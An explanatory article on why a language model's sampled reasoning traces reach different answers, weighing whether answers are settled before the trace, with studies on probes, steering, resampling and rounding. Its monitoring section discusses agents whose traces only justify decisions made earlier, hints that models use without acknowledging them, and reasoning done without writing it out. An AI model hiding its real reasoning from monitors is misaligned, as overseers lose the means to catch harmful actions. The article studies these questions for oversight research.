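# Settled answer or settled answer distribution: what disagreement across sampled reasoning traces shows about language models

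## How one prompt comes to yield different answers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece. Asking a model the same question twice can therefore produce two different answers. This is also true of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Spread is the disagreement among the final answers when a model runs many times on one prompt.

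Suppose a reasoning model answers one question 100 times, giving answer A in 70 runs and answer B in 30. This split does not establish that the model had no answer when it began to write, though that may be true in a given case. The reason has to do with where the randomness comes in.

Splits like this occur in practice. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, a résumé and asked it to answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. They ran every prompt 100 times and found eight on which the answer varied. On those eight, the model answered yes in an average of 46.3 percent of runs.

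### Tokens, scores and temperature

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Write z_v for the score of token v. Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

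p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the probability of v is proportional to exp(z_v / T). T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for an imaginary customer-service agent with a refund request in front of it and only four possible next tokens. The scores stay fixed and only the temperature changes:

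| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Changing the temperature T changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. The odds between any two tokens are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their scores. For the top two tokens the gap is 1.15, so the odds are about 10 to 1 at temperature 0.5, a little over 3 to 1 at 1, and less than 2 to 1 at 2.

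Drawing the token is the only random step. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up which token's share of that interval it falls in. At temperature 1, any number below 0.637 selects "look up order", a number between 0.637 and 0.839 selects "escalate case", and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats. All later scores depend on the chosen token, so an early draw can affect everything after it.

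Most systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. A top-k rule keeps the k most probable tokens. A top-p rule keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening the output of reasoning models, lists a temperature of 0.6, k of 20 and p of 0.95 as the recommended settings for Qwen3's reasoning mode. Under those settings, the agent in the table could never deny the request at this step, because the other three tokens cover more than 95 percent of the probability. A reported split such as 70/30 is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

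At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software normally takes the top-scoring token instead. Hydari and Iqbal explain that runs on a commercial service can still differ, because the server processes a request in a batch with other users' requests, and the make-up of the batch can slightly alter the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens nearly tie, that can be enough to change which one scores higher.

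### Traces, runs and the answer distribution

A trace is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, and a run is one trace together with its answer. Because each trace is produced by a long series of random draws, two runs on the same prompt will rarely share a trace, though they may well share an answer.

The quantity behind the 70/30 split is the answer distribution: the probability of each final answer to one prompt, at stated settings, over all the traces the model might have written. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write it as a sum over traces. With q for the prompt, c for a trace and a for an answer, it is

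p(a|q) = Σ_c p(c|q) · p(a|q,c)

Here p(c|q) is the chance that the model writes trace c, and p(a|q,c) is the chance that it gives answer a after completing that trace. Suppose that in 60 percent of traces the model sets up the problem in a way that leads to A with probability 0.95, and in the other 40 percent in a way that leads to A with probability 0.325. The total probability of A is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.57 + 0.13 = 0.70.

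Nobody can compute this sum directly for a real model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and traces are far longer. Researchers therefore sample runs and count the answers. If 70 of 100 runs answer A, they estimate the true probability of A at 0.70, give or take about nine percentage points.

The idea of summing over reasoning traces goes back at least to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. To improve accuracy, they sampled 40 outputs per question and took the most common answer, which raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B model on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. For this purpose, the minority answers can be treated as noise, but anyone who wants to know what the model had settled before it began to write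 has to explain them too.

The words "one prompt" in the definition matter because pooling answers from different prompts can create the appearance of spread. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had models play a two-player game in which each player picks one of two actions, and varied the order in which the prompt listed them. In one version of the game, the model Gemma 4, with reasoning switched on, picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Pooled over the two orders, that looks like an even split between the actions, even though no single prompt produced any spread.

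### The state before the first draw

The model first processes the prompt by turning its tokens into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passing these through many layers of arithmetic. The prompt state is the set of activations that exists once the model has read the prompt and before the software has drawn any token of the trace. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores, and only then does the software select a token. Hydari and Iqbal likewise note that a standard model's arithmetic involves no random branching and gives the same result each time if the weights, input and numerical conditions stay the same.

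So the model computes the prompt state before any random sampling, and apart from rounding differences, that state is the same in the 70 runs that end in A and the 30 that end in B.

### The tempting inference

Disagreement between runs doesn't by itself show that nothing was decided beforehand, because at least two quite different mechanisms would produce the same count of differing answers. We might well accept that inference for a person who changed their answer three times in ten, but a language model's runs need a closer look at which mechanism is involved.

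Suppose the prompt state strongly favours A, and every trace without an uncorrected mistake ends in A. Each trace has 30 places where an unlucky draw can introduce a mistake that the model never corrects. If the chance of this is 1.2 percent at each place, a run has a 0.988^30, or about 70 percent, chance of avoiding them all. The remaining runs end in B. In this case the answer was settled from the start, and the disagreement comes from sampling noise.

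A prompt state could also give a 70 percent chance to opening words that lean towards A and a 30 percent chance to opening words that lean towards B. The rest of the trace builds on whichever opening is sampled and always reaches the matching answer. The count is again about 70 to 30, and no run contains a mistake. The prompt state set only the odds of each answer, and the sampled opening determined which one a run reached.

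The claim that nothing was decided beforehand is false for both models, but for different reasons. Counting final answers cannot distinguish the two models, no matter how many runs are included.

These two mechanisms are simple versions of two general accounts of spread. On the settled-answer account, the prompt state already favours one answer, and runs that end elsewhere are slips caused by sampling noise. On the settled-distribution account, the prompt state fixes the odds of several answers, and sampling draws one of them. On a third account, which is closer to the tempting inference, what the model works out in the trace settles the answer.

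To go beyond counting answers, researchers have to look inside the model or interfere with the run. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity, such as the coming answer, from the model's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) apply their probe at the colon after "Let's think step by step", the last token before the reasoning starts. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. When Cox and colleagues steered a model towards "yes" on a sports question, it wrote a trace calling Lionel Messi a basketball player. Prefix resampling means cutting a trace and sampling many continuations from that point to estimate the answer distribution given what the model has written so far. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb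 and colleagues (2026) do this every 16 tokens, beginning with the empty trace. They sample 16 continuations at each cut, so their estimates move in steps of about six percentage points.

Probes and steering need access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. The providers of the three commercial models in Foster's study do not disclose the weights and return only summaries of the reasoning traces. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from smaller, open-weight models.

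### Why it matters for monitoring

AI developers increasingly use models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they need a way to stop an agent before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a now-common arrangement in which a second language model reviews the agent's actions, its reasoning text, or both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading the reasoning offers a real, though imperfect and possibly fragile, chance to catch an intention to misbehave.

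A monitor's chance of catching a bad action in time depends partly on when the choice is made. Suppose an agent opens a restricted file in 30 runs out of 100 and leaves it alone in the rest. If the agent has settled on leaving the file alone and opens it only by a slip, a probe on the prompt state would show a disposition to leave it alone, and the monitor would have to catch the slip in the trace or in the action itself. If only the odds are settled, a probe could show at most a 30 percent risk before the trace begins. That might be reason enough to withhold the task, but it would not identify the runs in which the agent opens the file. If the reasoning settles the choice, the steps that lead to opening the file are at least partly written in the trace, where a reader might spot them in time.

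People worry most about cases where the settled answer is harmful. The activations could then reveal that answer before the agent writes anything, while the trace might only justify a choice already made. A monitor may still be able to use such a trace. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) separates faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to reflect the process that produced the decision, from monitorability, which requires only that a monitor can detect the property in question from the output. A justification written after the fact can still mention the restricted file. Sometimes, though, the text contains nothing a monitor can use. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of how open-weight reasoning models respond to misleading hints, reports that the models did not acknowledge the hint in 11.8 percent of cases, and suggests monitoring activations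 to cover those cases.

How much a model could settle before it writes anything also depends on how much it can work out without writing, and that amount is growing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports from the same institute's tests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats this ability as one imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor through its reasoning. The ability is at most a sign of what a model could settle before the trace begins, because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still do the work in the trace when it has room to write.

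## The view that one answer is settled before the reasoning

A model that can answer an easy question directly may still write several paragraphs of reasoning because it was trained or prompted to. On the settled-answer account, this reasoning does not produce the answer, which the model fixed in advance. Cox and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc and the answer pre-committed.

They also argue that this behaviour is useful. If a model works out the right answer while reading the question but then makes a mistake in its written reasoning, most users would prefer that it give its first answer rather than follow the reasoning to a wrong one. Computation is also limited, so a confident model gains little from deriving the answer again. Keeping the early answer becomes a problem when it is wrong. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes the text that follows as advocacy, in which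 each step looks sound but the steps support a conclusion that never depended on them.

### One answer and a slip rate

Write a* for the answer that the prompt fixes, and e for the slip rate, the probability that a run ends anywhere else. With two possible answers, the account is

p(a*|q) = 1 − e  and  p(other answer|q) = e

On this view, a 70/30 split in favour of A means that the settled answer, a*, is A, and that the share of traces ending in a different answer, e, is 0.30. The sampling settings can change e, but a* depends only on the model and the prompt.

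On this view, the minority answers must be slips. All 100 runs share one prompt state, so if that state favours A, B cannot have been the settled answer in the 30 runs that ended in B.

This is easy to believe when e is 0.05 but much harder when e is close to 0.5. For an average prompt among the résumé cases from Macar and colleagues, the settled answer would be "no", and the model would give a different answer in 46 runs out of 100. Calling an answer settled is not very informative if it predicts the outcome only slightly better than a coin flip.

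Some researchers use "commitment" in a weaker sense. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" verdicts as continuations to compute the log-odds between them at each point of a trace. They count the model as committed once the log-odds favour the run's own final answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88 percent, and never switch again. In their main tasks, Qwen3-4B committed an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its verdict became readable. In the basic task, though, it committed at about token 26, well after the writing had begun, and the verdict came at about token 43. Because the definition uses the run's final answer as its reference, a run that slipped to B could also count as committed to B.

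Zhang and colleagues also warn against testing for early commitment by cutting a temperature-zero trace in the middle and letting the model continue at temperature zero. The model reproduces its original ending, so an unchanged answer is not evidence that it committed to that answer early.

### What slips should look like

The slip model predicts late reversals in many of the runs that end in B. In the earlier example, a trace has 30 places where an unlucky draw can ruin it, each with a 1.2 percent chance. Prefix resampling would put the probability of A at 70 percent at the start. In a run that does not slip, this would rise to 83 percent (0.988^15) by halfway and 100 percent by the end. In a run that slips, it would rise in the same way until the slip, then fall to zero. Because slips are spread almost evenly over the trace, about 45 percent of the runs that end in B should still favour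 A at halfway. Such late reversals would be rare if the opening words had determined the answer.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled from every token of one GPT-3.5 response and found a reversal of the kind this view predicts. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, led until token 34, when the distribution suddenly collapsed onto a wrong one, Mia Sara. But the original response was generated at temperature zero, so an unlucky draw cannot have caused the collapse.

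Jo's experiment comes closer to a direct test. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive. Over 210 runs, covering five versions of the prompt with the reasoning mode on and off, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. Jo then used an activation oracle, a second language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When applied to activations from just before the answer, the oracle gave "walk" in five of the six "drive" runs examined, while it gave "walk" in 17 percent of readings on unrelated prompts.

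That is what the settled-answer account predicts, since a run that ends in a different answer should still carry a*. But the evidence is thin, because the oracle got only three of those six runs right even when the activations included the answer itself. Also, nine of the ten "drive" answers came with the reasoning mode on. Longer traces give noise more chances to change the answer, but they also give the model more room to work out that the car has to come along. A late reversal for that reason would be a correction made by the reasoning, not an effect of noise.

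A slip can also show up as an answer that contradicts its own trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, counted such mismatches in Qwen3-32B by asking a question and then pushing back up to eight times without new evidence. In one exchange, the user asked only whether the model was sure, and the model again concluded in its trace that the answer was C but then wrote D. With reasoning on, the trace still reached the right answer in about half of the cases where the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In 84 percent of the mismatches, the right letter still had the highest probability just before the model wrote its letter. Such mismatches can therefore be measured, but the user's pressure set off these ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often sampling noise alone produces one.

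The third mark, an unlikely token at the point of departure, follows from arithmetic. The chance of reaching a* before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability p can therefore lower the chance by at most (1 − p)(1 − s), where s is the chance of reaching a* after that token. If the chance falls from 95 to 5 percent in one step, p can be no more than about 5 percent.

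Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for such steps in maths problems. They sampled 64 continuations at every token of 1,610 traces from seven small models and found 709 "cliff tokens", where the success rate fell by at least a threshold that varied from 18 to 24 points. Unlucky draws, in which the model sampled a token other than the top-scoring one, were clearly over-represented among these. They made up between 18 percent (Qwen3-8B) and 62 percent (Llama-3.2-1B) of each model's cliff tokens, but only about 3 to 5 percent of all tokens in the traces.

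They don't account for everything, however. In Qwen3-8B, 48 percent of the flagged tokens had a probability above 99 percent. By the bound above, such a token can lower the true success rate by at most one percentage point, so these cliffs are almost certainly noise in the estimates. About a third of Qwen3-8B's remaining cliffs fall on a token that was not the model's top choice.

Ko and colleagues also took failed traces and resampled them from just before and just after the first cliff. On one set of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 60 percent of continuations from before the cliff and 23 percent from after it. That single token greatly reduced the chance of a right answer, but 40 percent of the continuations from before it also failed, which is a high rate if the answer was already settled.

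### Reading yes or no before the reasoning

The evidence for this view comes mainly from probes and steering. Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples. The two options appeared in random order, so a probe could not succeed by learning the letter of the answer. The models sampled at temperature 0.7.

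For each model and task, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning on 500 questions. They averaged these over the questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations line up with this direction. They tested the probe on another 500 questions and reported the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

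| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The results are weakest for logical deduction, the task on which written reasoning improved accuracy most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers during the trace. The figures compare different questions, so they do not directly measure repeated runs of a single prompt.

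In another test, the researchers took 50 correct runs for each model and task, replaced the reasoning trace with an ellipsis and let the model answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. More answers changed when the researchers instead inserted a version of the trace with a planted mistake, including 52 to 78 percent on anachronisms. The paper describes the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that it exists before the reasoning but contrary text can overturn it. This gives the slip model a plausible mechanism, in which an unlucky draw puts a mistake into the text and the model then follows the text. The finding is harder to reconcile with the argument that a confident model should discount bad reasoning, because the models changed their answers most often on a task where the probes were nearly perfect.

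To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and used the direction, at a range of strengths, to steer the model towards the wrong answer as it wrote. As a baseline, they steered with random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe's. The random directions also flipped answers, levelling off at around 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing on a yes/no task. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every case, and the gap was widest in the two largest models, which random steering affected less.

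Some steered traces contained invented premises that supported the new answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's original answer to whether "telling on people" is appropriate was no. The steered trace equated telling on people with whistleblowing, described that as commendable and ended with yes. Other traces contained true premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them. In one example, Gemma 2 2B generated the premise that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then classified the statement that limes were the cheapest as implausible.

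Cox and colleagues use both patterns to defend their reading. They argue that inventing a premise that fits takes intact reasoning, so the steering has not simply broken the model. And when the premises stay true while the answer changes, the change cannot have come through the written argument. But a language model used to classify the outputs judged that many had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow even from those. When the researchers had it classify 200 of the flipped cases a second time to check its consistency, it put 122 in this category.

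None of the five models was trained specifically to reason at length. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on one that was, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering flipped almost no answers beyond the baseline. Cox and colleagues suggest that the trace does more to determine the answer in reasoning models. The GPT-OSS result matters more for explaining spread in such models than the high figures in the table.

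### Reading tool calls before the reasoning

Better evidence on reasoning models comes from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies the choice agents constantly make between calling an external tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. Its main models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and its test questions came from When2Call and BFCL.

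A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy then dipped about 5 percent of the way into the trace and was close to perfect by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time. Someone who holds the settled-answer view can cite that agreement as evidence. Where the two predictions differ, the cause may be a slip, or the reasoning may have changed the choice, and one trace per question is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

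To steer the models, Esakkiraja and colleagues again took the difference between two averages, this time for runs with and without a tool call. They subtracted it to suppress calls the model would have made and added it to induce calls it would not have made, using 100 fresh examples for each. The table gives the percentage of choices that flipped at three steering strengths, with reasoning on. The strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they were 10, 20 and 30 because the activations were larger.

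| Model and test set | Calls suppressed (%) | Calls induced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

Here too, the traces often gave reasons for the imposed choice. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B had declined. Under steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models judged how the traces had changed. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B switch to calling a tool, and in 53 of those they found that the trace had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

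Other choices stayed the same under steering. When asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, a steered model wrote more than three times as much as before, considering whether the tool accepted states or only cities, and then made the same tool call. An answer that stays the same when the reasoning trace is disturbed is about the best illustration of the settled-answer view.

### What the steering leaves open

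Neither study isolates the effect of the prompt state. Cox and colleagues add their vector at every position after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer, and leave the prompt's activations unchanged. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the answer token directly. This weakens their argument from cases that pair true premises with false conclusions, because steering only the last few tokens would produce the same pattern. Esakkiraja and colleagues steer the model both while it reads the prompt and while it writes. With the strongest steering, they induced tool calls from Qwen3-4B on When2Call in 62 percent of cases with reasoning on, but in only 29 percent with it off. Some of the effect therefore probably builds up during the trace. A cleaner test would alter only the prompt state and then let the model write without further steering.

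Counting flips between single runs can also overstate the effect of steering. Suppose a prompt yields A in 70 percent of runs and B in the rest, and the one recorded run answered A. A fresh run without steering will answer B 30 percent of the time, and each of those answers would count as a flip. If steered runs answer B half the time, the flip rate is 50 percent, but steering has raised the share of B answers by only 20 points.

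If each prompt has its own probability p of producing answer A, the expected flip rate without steering is the average of p(1 − p) across prompts divided by the average of p. For example, if half the prompts always produce A and the other half produce it 70 percent of the time, the expected flip rate is 0.105/0.85, or about 12 percent.

The remedy is to compare rates over many runs. To measure the effect of a hint, Macar and colleagues had a model answer each multiple-choice question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept the 40 questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's share by more than 10 percentage points. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of where deception takes hold in a trace, also estimates a rate of deception from sampled continuations and compares it with the rates in unsteered runs and in runs with a shuffled steering direction.

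Cox and colleagues include a strength of zero among their settings. If those runs draw fresh random numbers, their flip rate is the missing baseline. However, the paper compares the probe's direction with random directions and does not subtract the zero-strength rate. The random-direction runs partly make up for this, since they also contain resampling noise. They use a different set of questions, including some that the model had got wrong. Answers to those are probably less stable, which would make the baseline too high and understate the effect of the probe's direction. The extra flips from that direction are therefore unlikely to be resampling noise, but the size of the effect in percentage points remains unclear.

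The tool-call study has a sharper control. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true/false task, and no choices flipped in any model or test set. Resampling noise would have caused flips there too. If the control used 100 examples, as the main tests did, zero flips puts the background rate below about 3 percent. This makes GLM-Z1-9B's flip rates of 10, 9 and 11 percent hard to dismiss as noise, although noise would also produce a rate that stays flat regardless of steering strength.

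But a background rate that low means that, without steering, the model makes nearly the same choice every time on these prompts. The control therefore supports the steering result but also limits how widely it applies. Prompts that almost never yield a second answer cannot show whether, when another prompt splits 70/30 between A and B, the 30 runs that answer B are slips.

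## The view that only the probabilities are settled before the reasoning

Suppose a model answers the same prompt 100 times, giving answer A in 70 runs and answer B in 30. On the settled-answer account, the 30 runs that end in B must be mistakes. They need not be mistakes on the settled-distribution account, because the prompt state fixed only the probability of each answer.

### The identical-state argument

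The case for this view starts from what all the runs share:

1. With the weights fixed, the prompt state depends only on the prompt, so all 100 runs begin from the same one.
2. Whatever sends one run to A and another to B must therefore enter later, and the only thing that can first differ between runs is which token the software draws.
3. So before the first draw, no run contains a choice of its own. Nothing inside the model marks the twelfth run as one that will end in B.

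The answer is a function f(S, U) of the prompt state S and all the random numbers U used during a run. Since S is the same every time, the probability of B given S is 0.30 in every run, including those that answer B.

This rules out the explanation that the model picks A before 70 of the runs and B before the other 30. It doesn't rule out the settled-answer account, because all 100 runs could share a preference for A. It also doesn't show how much the reasoning affects the answer.

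When software fixes its random numbers in advance with a seed, S and the seed together determine the answer before the first token. But the seed is outside the model and no activation encodes it, so it would be odd to call this the model's choice.

### The secret-number game

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds imagine a user playing 20 questions with a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object. The user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. That could not happen if it had picked one object at the start and kept it.

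Shkolnikov describes a version in which the user asks a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". The software runs the model at temperature zero until the user asks for the number, then raises the temperature for that one reply, so every game is identical up to that question. If one game ends in 7 and another in 3, the two answers can't both have been settled beforehand. The model may have favoured 7 in both games, in which case random sampling produced the 3.

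Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. Asking for the report at temperature zero doesn't avoid the error, because the question adds tokens and so produces a new state. Prompting a model after a run to report when it settled on its answer has the same problem.

Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The software wrote the "DONE" reply itself, saved the model's state and measured the probabilities of the ten possible answers to a later question. The probability was spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, that option received about 99.9 percent of the probability. When Shkolnikov instead let sampling pick an option and added it to the conversation, the model later favored that option in about 99 percent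 of branches. This last condition is the closest to a reasoning trace, where a sampled token can constrain all the text after it.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) interprets such games differently, as evidence that a model's internal belief drifts. The researchers told a model to secretly select one of ten numbers or ten entities, and a second model asked it yes/no questions. After each turn, they branched off a copy of the conversation and asked the first model which target it had selected. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o's reported target changed in 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with entities. But Shkolnikov's models produced similar drift when nothing had established a choice, and almost none when the prompt stated one. The simpler reading is that the model held no belief about a selected target, and each new question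 could change which target was most probable.

### Looking for a hidden choice

The identical-state argument doesn't establish what the shared state contains. That state might still hold one particular number, the same in every game. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models for this. They told each model to think of an integer between 1 and 10, supplied a scripted reply saying it had done so, and asked whether the number was 1. In separate trials they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number.

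If a model has a number from 1 to 10 in mind and answers honestly, its probabilities of answering yes to the ten questions, one for each number, must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. Their outputs stated that they had a number in that range, but the answer for nearly every number was no.

A sum of 1 would not have proved that the model had a hidden number. Suppose the state fixes only odds, such as 60 percent for 7 and 40 percent for the rest, and the model answers every question by drawing from those odds. The sum is still 1, because the odds of all the numbers add up to 1. So the test can't distinguish a hidden number from hidden odds, though a very low sum counts against both. A commenter on *There is no one there*, a LessWrong forum post about a similar game, proposed this kind of check to see whether any one distribution over the numbers could explain the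 answers in all branches.

One version of GPT-4o came close to passing, with a sum of 1.085 for the range 1 to 10. It answered yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of trials, to 6 in 20 percent and to 8 in 12.5 percent. But the sum was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the near-perfect score for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

Huang and colleagues also had two models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others in size, weight and so on. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. This result is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o contradicted itself in 145 of 200 trials even when the researchers gave it both the object and the correct rankings.

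Their third test is more informative about reasoning models. It follows a magician's routine in which the model thinks of four numbers, shuffles them, sets one aside and removes others. The last number left should match the one set aside. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26 percent of 150 trials. With written reasoning, which lets a model record its choice, o3-mini succeeded in 97 percent of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in all of them.

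A choice made in the reasoning lasts only as long as the model can still see that text. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, note that standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns, so a secret word picked in the trace is gone by the next guess. They also offer a proof that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot answer consistently with a secret that the conversation hasn't yet revealed. Suppose two words both fit the conversation so far, but the correct reply to the next guess is different for each. The agent's reply depends only on the conversation, so it has the same probabilities whichever word is the secret, and it cannot be right for both.

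The proof assumes that either word could be the secret, so it doesn't apply to an agent that picks the same word every time. That fixed word would be the hangman equivalent of a settled answer. The proof excludes a secret that varies from game to game while the conversation stays the same, which is the identical-state argument again.

Activations may still hold content that the model does not write. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, another LessWrong post, reports that models with as few as 270 million parameters can carry a concept in their activations without writing it when the prompt tells them to think about it. But the prompt supplies that concept, so it is the same in every run.

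### Whether rounding could carry a choice

The argument assumes that all the runs share exactly the same activations, which may not be true on real hardware. As the first section explained, the make-up of a batch can change the rounding. If the activations differ slightly, those differences may encode which answer each run will give.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same.

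Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how large the rounding differences are. They ran each sequence through a small Qwen model both alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the scores at 32,640 steps. In one 16-bit number format, the top token changed at 0.19 percent of steps. All of those changes occurred where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, which means that at temperature 1 the top token was less than about 1.05 times as likely as the second. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format in common use, the top token changed at about 1 percent of steps, and in 32-bit arithmetic it never changed.

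Their bfloat16 figures allow a rough estimate of how far rounding could move a 70/30 split, assuming for simplicity that a single choice between two tokens decides the answer. A typical shift in the gap between the two scores is about 0.084, which would raise 70 percent to 72. Only one shift in a thousand exceeds 0.375, which would raise it to 77. For rounding to settle the answer on A, it would have to raise 70 percent to something like 99, which takes a shift of about 3.75.

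Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated runs 50 times on four models and tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The first figure slightly overstates the hardware's stability, because most of the tokens had probabilities close to zero, which could not vary much. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the ones that matter for a mixed answer, varied the most.

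Small differences can still grow. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests on maths problems, 54 percent of the texts generated at temperature zero differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. But the differences grow through the text. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small difference can change which one is chosen, and the later states build on that choice. An ordinary random draw takes effect in the same way. Such changes in token choice seem uncommon on a commercial service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds diverged only rarely, at a small number of token positions.

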